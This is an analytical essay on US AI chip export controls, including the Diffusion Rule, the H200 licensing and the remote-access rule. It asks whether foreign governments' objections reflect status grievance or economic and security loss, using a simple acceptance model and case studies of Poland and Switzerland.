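# Telling Status Grievance Apart from Economic and Security Interest in Objections to AI Controls

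## The controls, the objections and the interests behind them

AI controls are government limits on foreign access to AI chips, rented computing power or AI models. The United States imposed the controls discussed here, first on China in October 2022 and later, in milder forms, on much of the rest of the world. Governments subject to them object, and many complain of discrimination and exclusion while also warning that their industries will grow more slowly and that a rival has power over their supplies.

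Anyone who wants an objector's consent has a practical reason to find out which of these motives drives the objection. If the objection is about status, respectful terms may win consent, such as a seat in the right group or a gentler name for the restriction. Such terms will not work if the objection is about lost industry or lost security. A government that mistakes a material loss for a status grievance spends months on symbolic gestures while the loss continues and the objector looks for other suppliers. A government that makes the opposite mistake supplies chips when a change of wording might have been enough, and the objector may well keep complaining.

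### What the terms mean

A state's status is its recognised rank among states, or its recognised membership of a select group of them. A government can build its own data centres, but it cannot give itself higher status, because status consists in how others treat it.

An everyday example shows how status differs from the other interests at stake. The residents' committee of a block of flats locks the shared yard and gives most households a key. One resident without a key, a delivery driver, has to ring the caretaker and sign a book, and he tells the committee that this is an insult. Perhaps it is, since households no better than his have keys. But he also misses two deliveries every morning because of the wait at the gate, and the caretaker is the brother of a neighbour who is suing him, so a man with some reason to harm him decides whether his van gets out.

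If the committee pays him for the lost deliveries and he drops the complaint, an economic interest was behind it. If he takes the money and still wants a different caretaker, he has a security interest. If the committee pays him and replaces the caretaker, but he is just as angry about signing a book that nobody else signs, he has a status grievance.

A state's objection reflects an economic interest if it is about lost income, industry or growth, and a security interest if it is about lost military strength or dependence on a rival. Together, these losses are the state's material stake. Both kinds of objection would remain even if the state were treated with perfect respect. A status grievance is an objection to inferior rank or treatment, and it would remain even if the state were fully compensated for its material losses.

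The committee could also make smaller concessions. It could call the book a visitors' register and let the caretaker fill it in, so that the driver waits as long as before but nobody sees him sign. This would be a face-saving concession, a change of wording, form or ceremony that lets a government accept a measure without appearing to submit. Or the committee could add his name to the plaque of founding households in the hall. This would be an equal-status offer, which recognises the recipient as an equal without adding to his wealth or strength. Giving him a key would not be an equal-status offer, because it would also let him get the van out. A request for a face-saving concession does not prove a status grievance. A driver who cares only about his deliveries may still not want the neighbours to see him give in, and most governments have the same concern about their public at home.

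### Why states care about chips

An AI chip is a processor that does the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run an AI model. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, and the chips most in demand come from Nvidia, an American company. US policy has assumed that the number of chips matters. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced the AI Diffusion Rule to the premise that scale, above all in computing power, would probably unlock major breakthroughs within a decade. A government that accepts this premise has to care how many chips it can get.

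American officials have spoken openly about both the economic and the security stakes. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described AI as fast becoming central to security and economic strength, and warned of uses including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, described the chips it was keeping from China as "critical for military advantage". When a government says a measure is meant to hold back another country's military, that country plainly has a security interest in the measure, but that interest may not be why its diplomats protest.

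Dependence is the less obvious part of the security interest. A company without its own chips can rent capacity in a data centre, often in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives this as the usual meaning of "remote access". The company then depends on the data centre, which in turn depends on the US government. In November 2026, data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a US licence or stop, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained. The rule could apply even to chips that had left American possession long before.

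### The measures in order

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department restricts China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture them. A year later it tightens the rules and requires licences for sales to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners face no restrictions on chip purchases. Most other countries face a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each, with separate allowances for small orders and for companies that meet security standards. A government can double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes remain effectively shut out.
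- **April 2025.** The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20, a less powerful chip, to China. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Washington grants some licences in August.
- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announces the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule two days before companies have to comply with it. Formal repeal comes only in November 2026.
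- **December 2025.** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, a date that *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) puts at 8 December. From 15 January 2026 officials judge applications case by case, where previously they had presumed refusal, and a 25 per cent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States for testing.
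- **16 November 2026.** The Commerce Department releases its rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equated to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require licences, because US officials see a higher risk there that chips will end up in China.

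### What a wrong reading costs

The Diffusion Rule is the best illustration because it set both countries' access to chips and their rank. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The phrase is weak evidence of what those countries minded, because a new administration had every reason to list as many faults in the old one's policy as it could. It does show that the department responsible for the policy counted lower rank as a harm in its own right. The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the withdrawal answered complaints from both the technology industry and other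 countries, so it is unclear how much each group's complaints mattered.

The rule's design is more informative, because it offered a remedy for a shortage of chips but none for second-class rank. A country in the middle tier could double its chip allowance by agreement, but as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, the text did not mention any possibility of moving up to the favoured tier. Another 50,000 chips would have helped very little for a government whose data centres would never have come near the first 50,000. India was likely to hit the cap quickly because of its size, so for India the offer addressed a real loss.

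Carnegie's analysts also described two ways Washington can misjudge its bargaining position over chips. If it asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions. If it overrates what it has to offer, it alienates partners and loses sales to China. They were writing about leverage in general, but misreading a government's motive can lead to either mistake. Washington may give away chips to a government that wanted recognition, or overrate the value of a state visit to one that wanted chips.

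Security and economic interests are also easy to confuse with each other, and serving one can harm the other. Licensed chip sales partly offset a buyer's economic loss but increase its reliance on the seller. That may be why Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributed the restriction to a wish to depend less on American technology. Pride could also explain it, if Beijing was unwilling to accept a rival's second-best chips.

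### Controls and restraint proposals

Governments and companies also argue about restraint proposals, which call for developers or states to slow, cap or condition the development of advanced AI. The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI was about such proposals. Objectors sometimes treat restraint proposals and AI controls as a single policy of holding the objectors back, but the two differ in who carries the burden and whose agreement they need.

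A control restricts foreigners but not the state that imposes it. Under the H200 licensing terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The same document refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". "Superiority" can mean greater strength or higher rank, and a Chinese reader could object to either. A restraint proposal may also bind whoever proposes it, and a cap that applied equally to American and Chinese developers would not set a ratio between the two countries.

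An equal limit could still provoke all three kinds of objection. If it is adopted while one country leads, it may hold the other in second place. The trailing government might object because it would give up economic growth, because the military gap would remain, or because it resents ranking second.

Restraint proposals also depend more on consent than controls do. Washington can enforce a control against China's wishes as long as chip sellers and data centres comply. A Chinese protest may lead to retaliation or more smuggling, but it doesn't cancel the rule. A proposal for mutual restraint has no effect on a state that declines to join, so misreading an objection can end the proposal. The two kinds of measure also interfere with each other. American and Chinese officials expected to open a dialogue on AI safety in the same week as the remote-access rule, and The Straits Times' *China warns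 US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over hardware might affect it. A Chinese refusal to discuss restraint that week could have been an objection to the control.

### Two kinds of objector

The United States denies China its best chips and, in doing so, openly states that it regards China as an adversary. China loses computing power, and its companies lose business. Beijing would therefore have reason to object whether it cared about status, economics or security, so the objection alone is almost no evidence of its motive.

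The other objectors are friendly states that Washington ranked below other friendly states. The Diffusion Rule left Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel out of the top tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) counted almost two dozen NATO members in the middle tier, along with India, and judged that the practical effect on most countries would be limited because few had the ambition and the means to build very large data centres. The United States is not a rival of Poland or Switzerland, so fear of depending on an enemy mostly does not explain their objections. That leaves a fairly small material loss and a published list that put some allies above others. These states are therefore a useful comparison with China, though an imperfect one, since a government may care a good deal about data centres it has not built yet.

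With either kind of objector, a single statement can reflect all three motives. On 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule appeared, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures to safeguard the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", The Straits Times reported. "Development" is an economic interest and "security" is a security interest. "Sovereignty" is the closest of the three to status, but it is not the same thing, because a government can want control over its own affairs without caring where it ranks. The ministry added that the rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders. That could be a complaint about disrespect, or just about not receiving what China had bargained for.

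Vivid language is not enough to identify the motive behind an objection either. In December 2026 a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", an image of exclusion. Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions* carried the remark beside reports that the latest restrictions had slowed work on some Chinese AI models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quoted Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, who had already said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau was describing a material loss and did not mention rank. But he speaks for a company that needs computing power, and the spokesman speaks for a state, so their words may differ as much because of their jobs as because of what either of them minded most.

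## What each explanation predicts

A refusal alone doesn't show why a government objects. A government that needs chips will reject a cap on them, and so will one that objects only to its place on the list. The two will respond differently to some improved offers, and a simple rule for how governments decide lets us work out which ones.

### A rule for accepting and refusing

Suppose a government weighs what a measure does to its economy, its security and its rank, and accepts the measure if

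economic effect + security effect + (weight on status × change in rank) ≥ 0

"Accepting" means that the government tolerates the measure without retaliating or trying to get around it. The economic and security effects are in billions of dollars a year, with losses negative. The change in rank is the number of steps up or down, so a fall from the top tier of a list to the next is −1. The weight on status is the sum the government would give up each year to avoid falling one step. No finance ministry keeps such a figure, and security is almost as hard to price, but rough estimates are enough here.

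Arden and Belmar are two invented states, both allied with a country that caps their chip purchases and moves them down one tier. Both gain 2 in security because the same measure keeps chips from a shared adversary. Arden has big plans for data centres, so it loses 8 economically, but it gives status a weight of 1, so the one-tier drop subtracts only 1 more. Belmar has small plans and loses 2 economically, but it gives status a weight of 7, so the same drop subtracts 7. Each total is −7, so both states refuse, and their refusals look the same. The capping country then tries two better offers.

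| Offer | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| The original measure | −8 + 2 − 1 = −7, refuses | −2 + 2 − 7 = −7, refuses |
| Economic loss made good, rank still lower | 0 + 2 − 1 = +1, accepts | 0 + 2 − 7 = −5, refuses |
| Rank restored, no extra chips | −8 + 2 + 0 = −6, refuses | −2 + 2 + 0 = 0, accepts |

If the capping country had asked each government for its price, it could not have told them apart, because both would have named 7. Enough money buys off Belmar too, because the rule adds rank and money together in one currency. (A government that would not sell its rank at any price has a very large weight on status.) But 7 is less than Arden lost and three and a half times what Belmar lost. The price is informative only when compared with a measured loss, so the informative offer is compensation equal to that loss.

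A government with a security interest behaves like Arden, except that money may not make up for its loss. It needs to regain the strength it lost or get a supplier that no rival can control.

### The predictions

If the cap were so generous that neither state ever reached it, but both still dropped a tier, Arden's total would rise to +1 and it would stop objecting. Belmar's would rise only to −5, so it would still object. An objection that continues when the material loss is close to zero is therefore good evidence of a status grievance, which is why the smaller allies in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier are worth studying.

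Explaining face-saving concessions requires an extra term for the political damage a government suffers at home when it appears to give in. With its rank restored, Belmar is at exactly zero, so even a small domestic penalty would make it refuse again, and a change of wording could then rescue the deal. The same change would not win over Arden, which is at −6. A face-saving concession moves governments that are already close to accepting, and its success is weak evidence of what brought them close.

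The prediction about privacy comes from considering the audience, not from the rule. An official who talks of humiliation to please a crowd at home or embarrass a foreign negotiator has less reason to do so in an internal memorandum.

| Question | Status grievance | Economic interest | Security interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the objection grow with the material loss? | Hardly; it follows the drop in rank | Yes, with lost income and industry | Yes, with lost strength and dependence on a rival |
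| Does the complaint about rank persist in private? | Yes | No; officials discuss quantities and prices | No; officials discuss supply and the rival's intentions |
| Does the objection yield to a face-saving concession? | Only if the wording or ceremony was itself the slight | Only if the loss is almost covered already | Only if the loss is almost covered already |
| Does it yield to an equal-status offer? | Yes | No | No |
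| Does it yield to compensation equal to the loss? | No | Yes | Not to money, but yes to restored strength or secure supply |

An observation is useful here if one explanation makes it much more likely than the others do. The rows on equal-status offers and compensation come closest to meeting this standard, because the explanations have opposite answers there. The row on face-saving concessions is the weakest. All of the answers depend on being able to distinguish status from material interest, which a fair number of scholars doubt is possible.

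### Where the motives run together

Anne Clunan, a political scientist who has written on Russia's ambitions, explained in a roundtable on a book about rising powers (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*) that realist scholars treat status as a resource because it brings a state influence and authority. The objects that mark high rank, such as battleships and nuclear weapons, also make their owner stronger, and AI chips seem to do the same. A government that asks to join the top tier may want the honour, or it may expect its members to write the next set of rules and get the next generation of chips first.

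The rule can handle this if the analyst counts any trade or protection that a government expects to gain from its rank as an economic or security effect. The weight on status then covers only what the government would still care about if rank never brought it anything else. This separates the three motives in principle, but it makes the equal-status offer hard to construct in practice, because the offer must not imply any later benefits. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth's *Status in World Politics* lists the usual markers of status, which vary greatly in how much they bring besides recognition. A formal state visit may be close to pure recognition, while a permanent seat on the UN Security Council also gives its holder a veto.

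Governments can also use grievance as a bargaining tool. Other governments can check a claim about lost chip imports against trade figures, but they cannot verify a claim about wounded dignity. Arden's negotiators might therefore copy Belmar's language to win larger concessions. The other side may then take them at their word and offer a summit and a place of honour but no chips, and Arden would have to turn down what it said it wanted. A government's response to such an offer is therefore better evidence of its motives than its speeches are.

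Some leaders talk about their country's rank to win support at home. Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025) gives the example of the British government, which called itself a leader of nuclear disarmament in the 2000s while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few foreigners recognised it as a leader, but the claim helped make the weapons acceptable to government supporters who disliked them. In Beaumont's account, a leader can build policy around the country's rank without personally caring about it, as long as the public cares.

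There is no clear answer to whether such a leader has a status grievance. If voters would throw a government out for accepting second-tier treatment, it will refuse compensation just as Belmar does. But its ministers should not sound very hurt in private, and it should be more willing than Belmar to settle for wording that satisfies the voters. The case is hard to classify because the rule gives a state a single weight on status, as if the state were a person. In *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics* (2019), the political scientist Steven Ward criticised the leading theories for the same simplification, because they take findings about individuals and apply them to whole states. In his book *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, he argued that foreign denials of rank help hardliners defeat moderates at home. On that view, the weight on status belongs to whoever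 is in charge, and it can jump from 2 to 7 when the government changes.

Complaints of unfairness are easy to mistake for complaints about rank, but they are different. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) quotes President Obama, who complained of free riders and told the British prime minister to "pay your fair share" of military spending. President Trump said much the same about NATO. The United States held the highest rank in that alliance, so its complaint can hardly have been about rank. Governments may also object to unfair procedures. Oh (2025), summarising research on race and rising powers, included procedural unfairness among the things that push a state to defy the existing order. One way to separate concern for fairness from concern for rank is to imagine that Washington sorted countries by published criteria, applied evenly, and that Belmar still landed in the middle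 tier. Belmar's government should accept that result if it wanted fairness, but would still object if it wanted rank.

### Can anyone measure status?

Most scholars use the definition from Paul and colleagues, who describe status as collective beliefs about a state's ranking on attributes that others value, such as wealth, armed strength or culture. Status therefore depends on what governments believe other governments believe. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. One team in Paul and colleagues' volume counted the embassies in a country's capital and the state visits it received. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a book by Marina Duque also measures recognition through the network of embassies and examines mismatches between a state's resources and its standing.

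Embassy counts are little help in analyzing a dispute over chips, because they track a country's general reputation and change slowly. AI controls are in one respect easier to study than most of the cases these scholars examine, because the Diffusion Rule published its tiers. Anyone could see a country's change in rank, at least on that list, but not how much weight the country gave to status.

MacDonald and Parent (2021), in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, reviewed four books on status, including Ward's, and argued that the agreed definition hides a contradiction. Status can mean either membership of a group or standing, meaning a place in an order. Many states can share a membership, but standing is scarcer because one state rises only when another falls. They also found that the proposed ways in which status affects behaviour often conflict, and that scholars disagree over whether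 numbers or close description capture status better.

The distinction between membership and standing weakens the table's prediction about equal-status offers. Such an offer answers a grievance about membership but may not satisfy a government that wants to come first. Paul and colleagues give the example of Germany, which after unification and industrialisation was no longer content to be one great power among several and wanted at least to equal Britain, if not surpass it. If China's grievance were that it is shut out of a group of two, recognition as America's equal would meet it. If China's aim were first place, its leaders might reject the same recognition, and an observer would wrongly conclude that status had nothing to do with it. Acceptance of an equal-status offer is therefore stronger evidence for a status grievance than rejection is against one.

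MacDonald and Parent also thought that scholars had overlooked how status can promote cooperation. The acceptance rule already allows for this, since rank can rise as well as fall. A government might accept a restraint proposal that hurt its economic or security interests because signing put it among the responsible powers. The weight it gave to status would then count in favour of the deal.

Reinhard Wolf objected to the standard definition on different grounds. Clunan's review places his 2011 article on respect among studies that treat recognition by others as necessary for a state to be satisfied with its status. In a later article, *Taking interaction seriously*, he argued that research on collective beliefs misses what happens between two particular states and neglects the most intense injuries to status, which are humiliating acts and relationships. He distinguished prestige from what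 he called role status, which concerns the unequal roles that states play towards each other.

This distinction is useful for chips because a country can enjoy high prestige as an AI power and still have to ask a foreign government for permission to buy a processor. The delivery driver who objected to signing the caretaker's book had the same complaint. Adding his name to the plaque of founding households would raise his prestige in the building, but he would still have to sign the book. If Wolf is right, a state visit may fail as an offer of equal status because it honours the guest but leaves the licence requirement in place.

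Ward adds a distinction between the kinds of dissatisfaction that status can produce. A state may want more territory, power or rank within the existing order, it may reject the order's rules and institutions, or it may do both, which Ward calls radical revisionism. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government that asked for promotion to the top tier was accepting Washington's right to sort countries into tiers, but promotion would not satisfy a government that denied that right.

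Ward also distinguishes pursuing status from rejecting an order. States that pursue status have to persuade others to recognise them, so they have some reason to welcome recognition. States that have met a "glass ceiling", a barrier that seems permanent and unjust, may stop trying and turn to protest or withdrawal. Such a government may refuse an offer of equal status because it no longer trusts such offers. The most obvious test for a status grievance, whether a government accepts equal status when offered it, could therefore miss the governments with the strongest grievance.

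### Why a state denies another's rank

The motives of the state that imposes a measure also matter. Ward's 2020 article, *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations*, examines such motives through the United States' refusal to grant Japan equal status in the decades before the Second World War. Ward described accommodation as behaviour that signals whether a claim to the rights of a certain rank is valid. A government may deny the claim because it is anxious about its own position, because it has interests unrelated to status that conflict with those rights, or because it fears that recognition would weaken ideas that support international and domestic order.

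A policy can insult a country without being meant to. Washington could withhold chips from China for purely military reasons, and Beijing could still be correct that it had been denied a right that leading powers enjoy. American officials who say they meant no disrespect may be honest, but that doesn't show that the Chinese grievance is invented.

The Japanese case also casts doubt on the assumption that recognition is easy to give. In the exchange over his book, Ward mentions a series of crises over race and the treatment of Japanese immigrants abroad. If American leaders denied Japan equality partly to protect a racial order at home, a declaration of equality may have been the hardest concession for them to make, even with no ships or territory attached. So a government's never having been offered equal status is not evidence that it wanted something else.

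### Asking what would have changed the decision

Beaumont's most serious criticism is that researchers, who cannot observe motives, have usually inferred a status motive from the absence of a good material one. This works for obvious cases, such as a country that buys an aircraft carrier and leaves it to rust at the dock. It works badly for something like a nuclear arms race, where a state has other plausible reasons to want to be ahead, and chips are much closer to that case.

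The usual method treats status as whatever remains after accounting for the economic and security effects, so any error in measuring those effects gets counted as status. Suppose an analyst records Belmar's economic loss as 2 when it is 8. Only a status grievance would then seem to explain Belmar's refusal, even though Belmar may not have one.

Kanti Bajpai, another of Ward's reviewers, raised a similar point. In each historical case, Ward questioned the material explanations but eventually conceded that material factors had probably played a significant part too. Bajpai asked how analysts, or rival governments, could tell whether a state seeks status for its own sake or as a means to power. He listed Chinese policies that could fit either motive, such as building an aircraft carrier fleet, which protects China and also makes it look like a great power.

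Ward replied that it was neither possible nor necessary to exclude wealth and security from, for instance, Japan's interest in Manchuria. He was asking only why a state changed course at a particular moment. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, after the League rejected its claim that its intervention in Manchuria was legitimate. Ward argued that Japan had nothing concrete to gain by leaving. He also argued that Kaiser Wilhelm II called his war council of December 1912 out of anger at British obstruction, not because he had learned anything new about the military balance.

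This is a good reply, but it proves less than it may seem to. If leaving the League brought Japan no material gain and little material loss, then economic and security interests had almost no effect on the decision, and even a slight concern for status would have settled it. The episode suggests that status mattered to Japan. It cannot show that status mattered enough to explain the occupation of Manchuria, where Japan had large material interests at stake, and Ward did not claim that it mattered that much.

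His approach does point to a better question than "what was the real motive?" A motive matters to a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Without its concern for rank, Arden's total rises from −7 to −6, so it still refuses, and status did not matter. Without its economic loss, it accepts. Belmar would accept without its concern for rank but would still refuse without its economic loss. This definition doesn't require anyone to judge how much a minister cared about pride relative to profit, and it allows for a government being deeply offended by a slight that did not change its decision.

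The test needs one change, as a third invented state, Corvia, shows. Corvia loses 4 economically, gains 1 in security and falls one tier with a status weight of 4, so its total is also −7. Removing either the economic loss or the concern for rank raises the total only to −3, so Corvia still refuses. The simple version of the test would wrongly imply that neither motive mattered, even though Corvia has no other reason to refuse. The solution is to compensate for one loss before testing the other. With its economic loss covered, Corvia accepts if its rank is restored and refuses if it is not, so status matters. Reversing the order shows that the economic loss matters too.

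Real negotiators can make this mistake. If a government offers Corvia recognition and Corvia still refuses, the government will conclude that Corvia's talk of dignity was a cover for money. If it offers money instead, it will conclude the opposite. China could easily be in Corvia's position, because the same American rules reduce its income, military strength and rank, and then its response to any single concession would reveal little about its motives. Experimenters can write scenarios that remove one motive at a time. With real governments, analysts have to find out how large the material loss is before they can treat a refusal after compensation as evidence of another motive.

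## Measuring what the objecting state stands to lose

Compensation equal to the loss can reveal a government's motive only if somebody has worked out the loss. For chip controls, the calculation starts with the number of chips a country would have bought without the measure. The analyst subtracts the chips it can still buy, including any that exceptions allow, and puts a value on the shortfall:

economic loss = (chips wanted − chips allowed) × value of each missing chip

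A country that wants fewer chips than the measure allows has no shortfall, so its loss is zero.

When a country can't buy a chip, it keeps the money it would have spent, so its loss is not the chip's full price. Suppose a company would have paid $30,000 for a chip and earned $40,000 from it. Without the chip, it is $10,000 worse off. If it can rent the same computing power abroad for $4,000 more than the chip would have cost, it loses only $4,000. Multiplying the number of missing chips by Nvidia's prices will therefore usually overstate the loss, though this method also misses some losses, such as researchers who emigrate to find computing power.

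Security effects can be gains as well as losses. A cap may slow a country's own military projects but also keep chips from its enemies. Nobody can price these effects well, so it is often more honest to record their direction and rough size than to invent a figure.

The last step is to check whether states that stand to lose more also protest more. All the estimates of loss should be forecasts from the time of the protest, because governments react to what they expect to lose. Forecasts are also the only estimates available for the Diffusion Rule, because Washington withdrew it before companies had to comply.

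### How large the cap was

The rule set its caps in units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, calculates the score of Nvidia's H100 as 990 × 16 = 15,840 units. Each country in the middle tier could receive 790 million units, or about 49,900 H100s.

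The brief also suggests another way to calculate the cap. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the data, and using that speed would lower the cap to about 24,950 chips. Other official figures support the larger number. The White House described the rule's small-order limit as roughly 1,700 advanced chips and its limit for trusted national companies as 320,000, and both figures match the limits in the rule if an H100 scores 15,840.

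The period an allowance covers matters just as much. The regulation, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets a single allowance for 2025 to 2027 and excludes chips shipped before 2025. Officials would presume approval of licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. The Swiss science association CH++ divided the allowance by three and got about 16,500 chips a year. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* then gave 16,500 as the total for all three years, which made the Swiss allowance look a third of its real size.

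A good many chips did not count towards the cap at all:

- Any buyer, taken together with its parent company, could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 chips per country by the end of 2027.
- Approved companies from the top tier, a group that could include the big American cloud providers, could place up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips fell outside the national caps.
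- Weaker chips such as the H20 were free of the cap, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out.

These exceptions can reverse an estimate of what a state would lose. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* warned that if Switzerland's 20 largest companies used 500 chips each, they would consume 60 per cent of a year's quota. But orders of 500 chips are well below the small-order limit, so they need not have counted against the quota. The 20 companies could have bought about 102,000 chips over three years through that exception alone, twice the national cap.

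### Poland's loss and Poland's complaint

Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips when the rule appeared, mostly in universities and research centres, according to PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute with no obvious reason to play down the harm, judged the short-term effects minor. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, said that the country used less than 10 per cent of the cap and that the cap would not halt Polish AI that year or the next (Notes from Poland, 2025).

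Poland's budget is a better guide to its future demand for chips than the number it already has. The government had announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI in November 2024, and a minister promised another 4.5 billion for an AI fund in 2025. If these sums didn't overlap, all the money went on chips, and each chip cost €30,000 installed, Poland could have bought about 43,000, which is still below the cap. The real number would have been far lower, because much of the fund was EU money that was not reserved for AI. Two more years of funding on that scale would have brought the total to about 129,000 chips, so Poland could have passed the cap by spending roughly two-fifths of the three-year total on them, which is still a high share for a fund that had other purposes. Private companies would have added to demand, though many of their purchases would have fallen under the exceptions.

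The best estimate of Poland's shortfall is zero for 2025 and 2026, and probably zero for 2027, but senior politicians still protested. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collected and translated their statements. President Duda complained that Poland had been put in the "second basket", among countries that Washington did not regard as its most trusted friends. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister, called the decision incomprehensible and wanted the United States to treat EU countries equally. The digital ministry objected that nobody had consulted it. Jarosław Królewski, an AI entrepreneur, called the decision perhaps the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

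This is fairly good evidence that a present shortage of chips was not the reason for the protest. It is weaker evidence of a status grievance, because several other motives remain possible. A government can resent a lack of consultation without caring about its rank, and the digital ministry's complaint fits that well. Duda's remark about trust could also reflect a security interest. Poland relies on American protection against Russia, so a public sign that Washington trusts it less than Germany would worry even a president who didn't care about status.

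In their article, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła reasoned that Polish concerns probably did not come from a disagreement over defence, since Poland and the United States had grown closer since 2022. They blamed how Washington had communicated the tiers. That may be right, but it is an argument by elimination, and it doesn't separate hurt pride from doubts about American protection.

### Other states in the same tier

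The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier. These were the 13 countries that have joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. All 17 had the same cap and published rank, so differences in their reactions ought to reveal something about motive.

| State | Advanced chips already in the country | Share of a 50,000-chip cap | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | About 5,000 | 10% | President and several ministers complain; embassy asks Washington for an explanation |
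| Switzerland | 10,752 in its main supercomputer | 22% | Economics minister questions the category; government hires a Washington law firm |
| Portugal | Not known | Not known | Apparently little public comment |

The middle columns give only a sense of scale, since chips from before 2025 did not use up any of the allowance.

Any loss to Switzerland was also far off. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, an associate director of the national supercomputing centre, told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for the time being and that the restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, said the categories were hard to understand and asked whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. He was asking about the reasons for the ranking, but he could also have learned from the answer how large a loss to expect.

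Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported in April 2025 that his government's economics secretariat had since hired the law firm Akin Gump to help Switzerland gain full access to chips. Paying a lobbyist is better evidence of serious concern than giving an interview. But it doesn't show whether Switzerland wanted the chips or the rank, because the only obvious route to full access was a place in the top tier, which would have provided both. Newspapers also said that the contract covered American tariffs on Swiss goods, so chips may have been only part of the reason for hiring the firm.

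Some of the Swiss indignation rested on a mistake. CH++ found Switzerland's category hard to understand partly because, it claimed, almost all other European countries were in the top tier. In fact, only 12 were. Correcting the mistake would not have changed Switzerland's measured loss, but it would have made the country's demotion look smaller. To explain a protest, an analyst therefore has to know both the actual ranking and what the protesters believed it was.

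Portugal may be a useful contrast. PISM wrote that criticism came from a number of countries that had joined the EU since 2004, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, described Poland and the Baltic states as deeply concerned. Neither mentioned protests from Portugal. Portuguese officials may have complained in private or left the matter to the European Commission, which objected on behalf of all the affected members. But if older members such as Portugal did object less, then countries that dropped equally far on the list differed in how much they protested.

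The status explanation can account for that difference. On this view, governments resent a gap between the rank they think they deserve and the one they receive. For the newer members, the list repeated an old division between western and eastern Europe, and Poland may have expected a higher place than it got. MP-IDSA noted that the middle tier put Singapore, a trusted US partner, alongside Yemen. Singapore had more cause for offence than Yemen, which nobody would expect to protest at being left off a list of America's closest allies.

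Security can also explain this pattern, since Poland and the Baltic states are closer to Russia than Portugal is. Material interest could explain it too, if Poland had bigger plans for AI than Portugal did. Separating these explanations would require demand estimates for all 17 countries, and some countries where the explanations predict different reactions, such as a newer EU member with small AI plans and little fear of Russia.

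India would be a useful comparison because its demand for chips was larger than Poland's. MP-IDSA mentioned an Indian plan for a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, a fifth of the cap, and private companies would have wanted many more. If lost chips drove the protests, Indian ministers should have been angrier than Polish ones.

### The case for a material motive

Someone who thinks Poland had an economic interest can accept all these figures and still argue that the cap was costly. Standerski thought the limit would become a problem in the long term, and PISM agreed that 50,000 chips would not be enough for a private Polish company to build a leading model. Demand for computing power has also grown rapidly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) put worldwide spending on data centres that year at almost $1 trillion.

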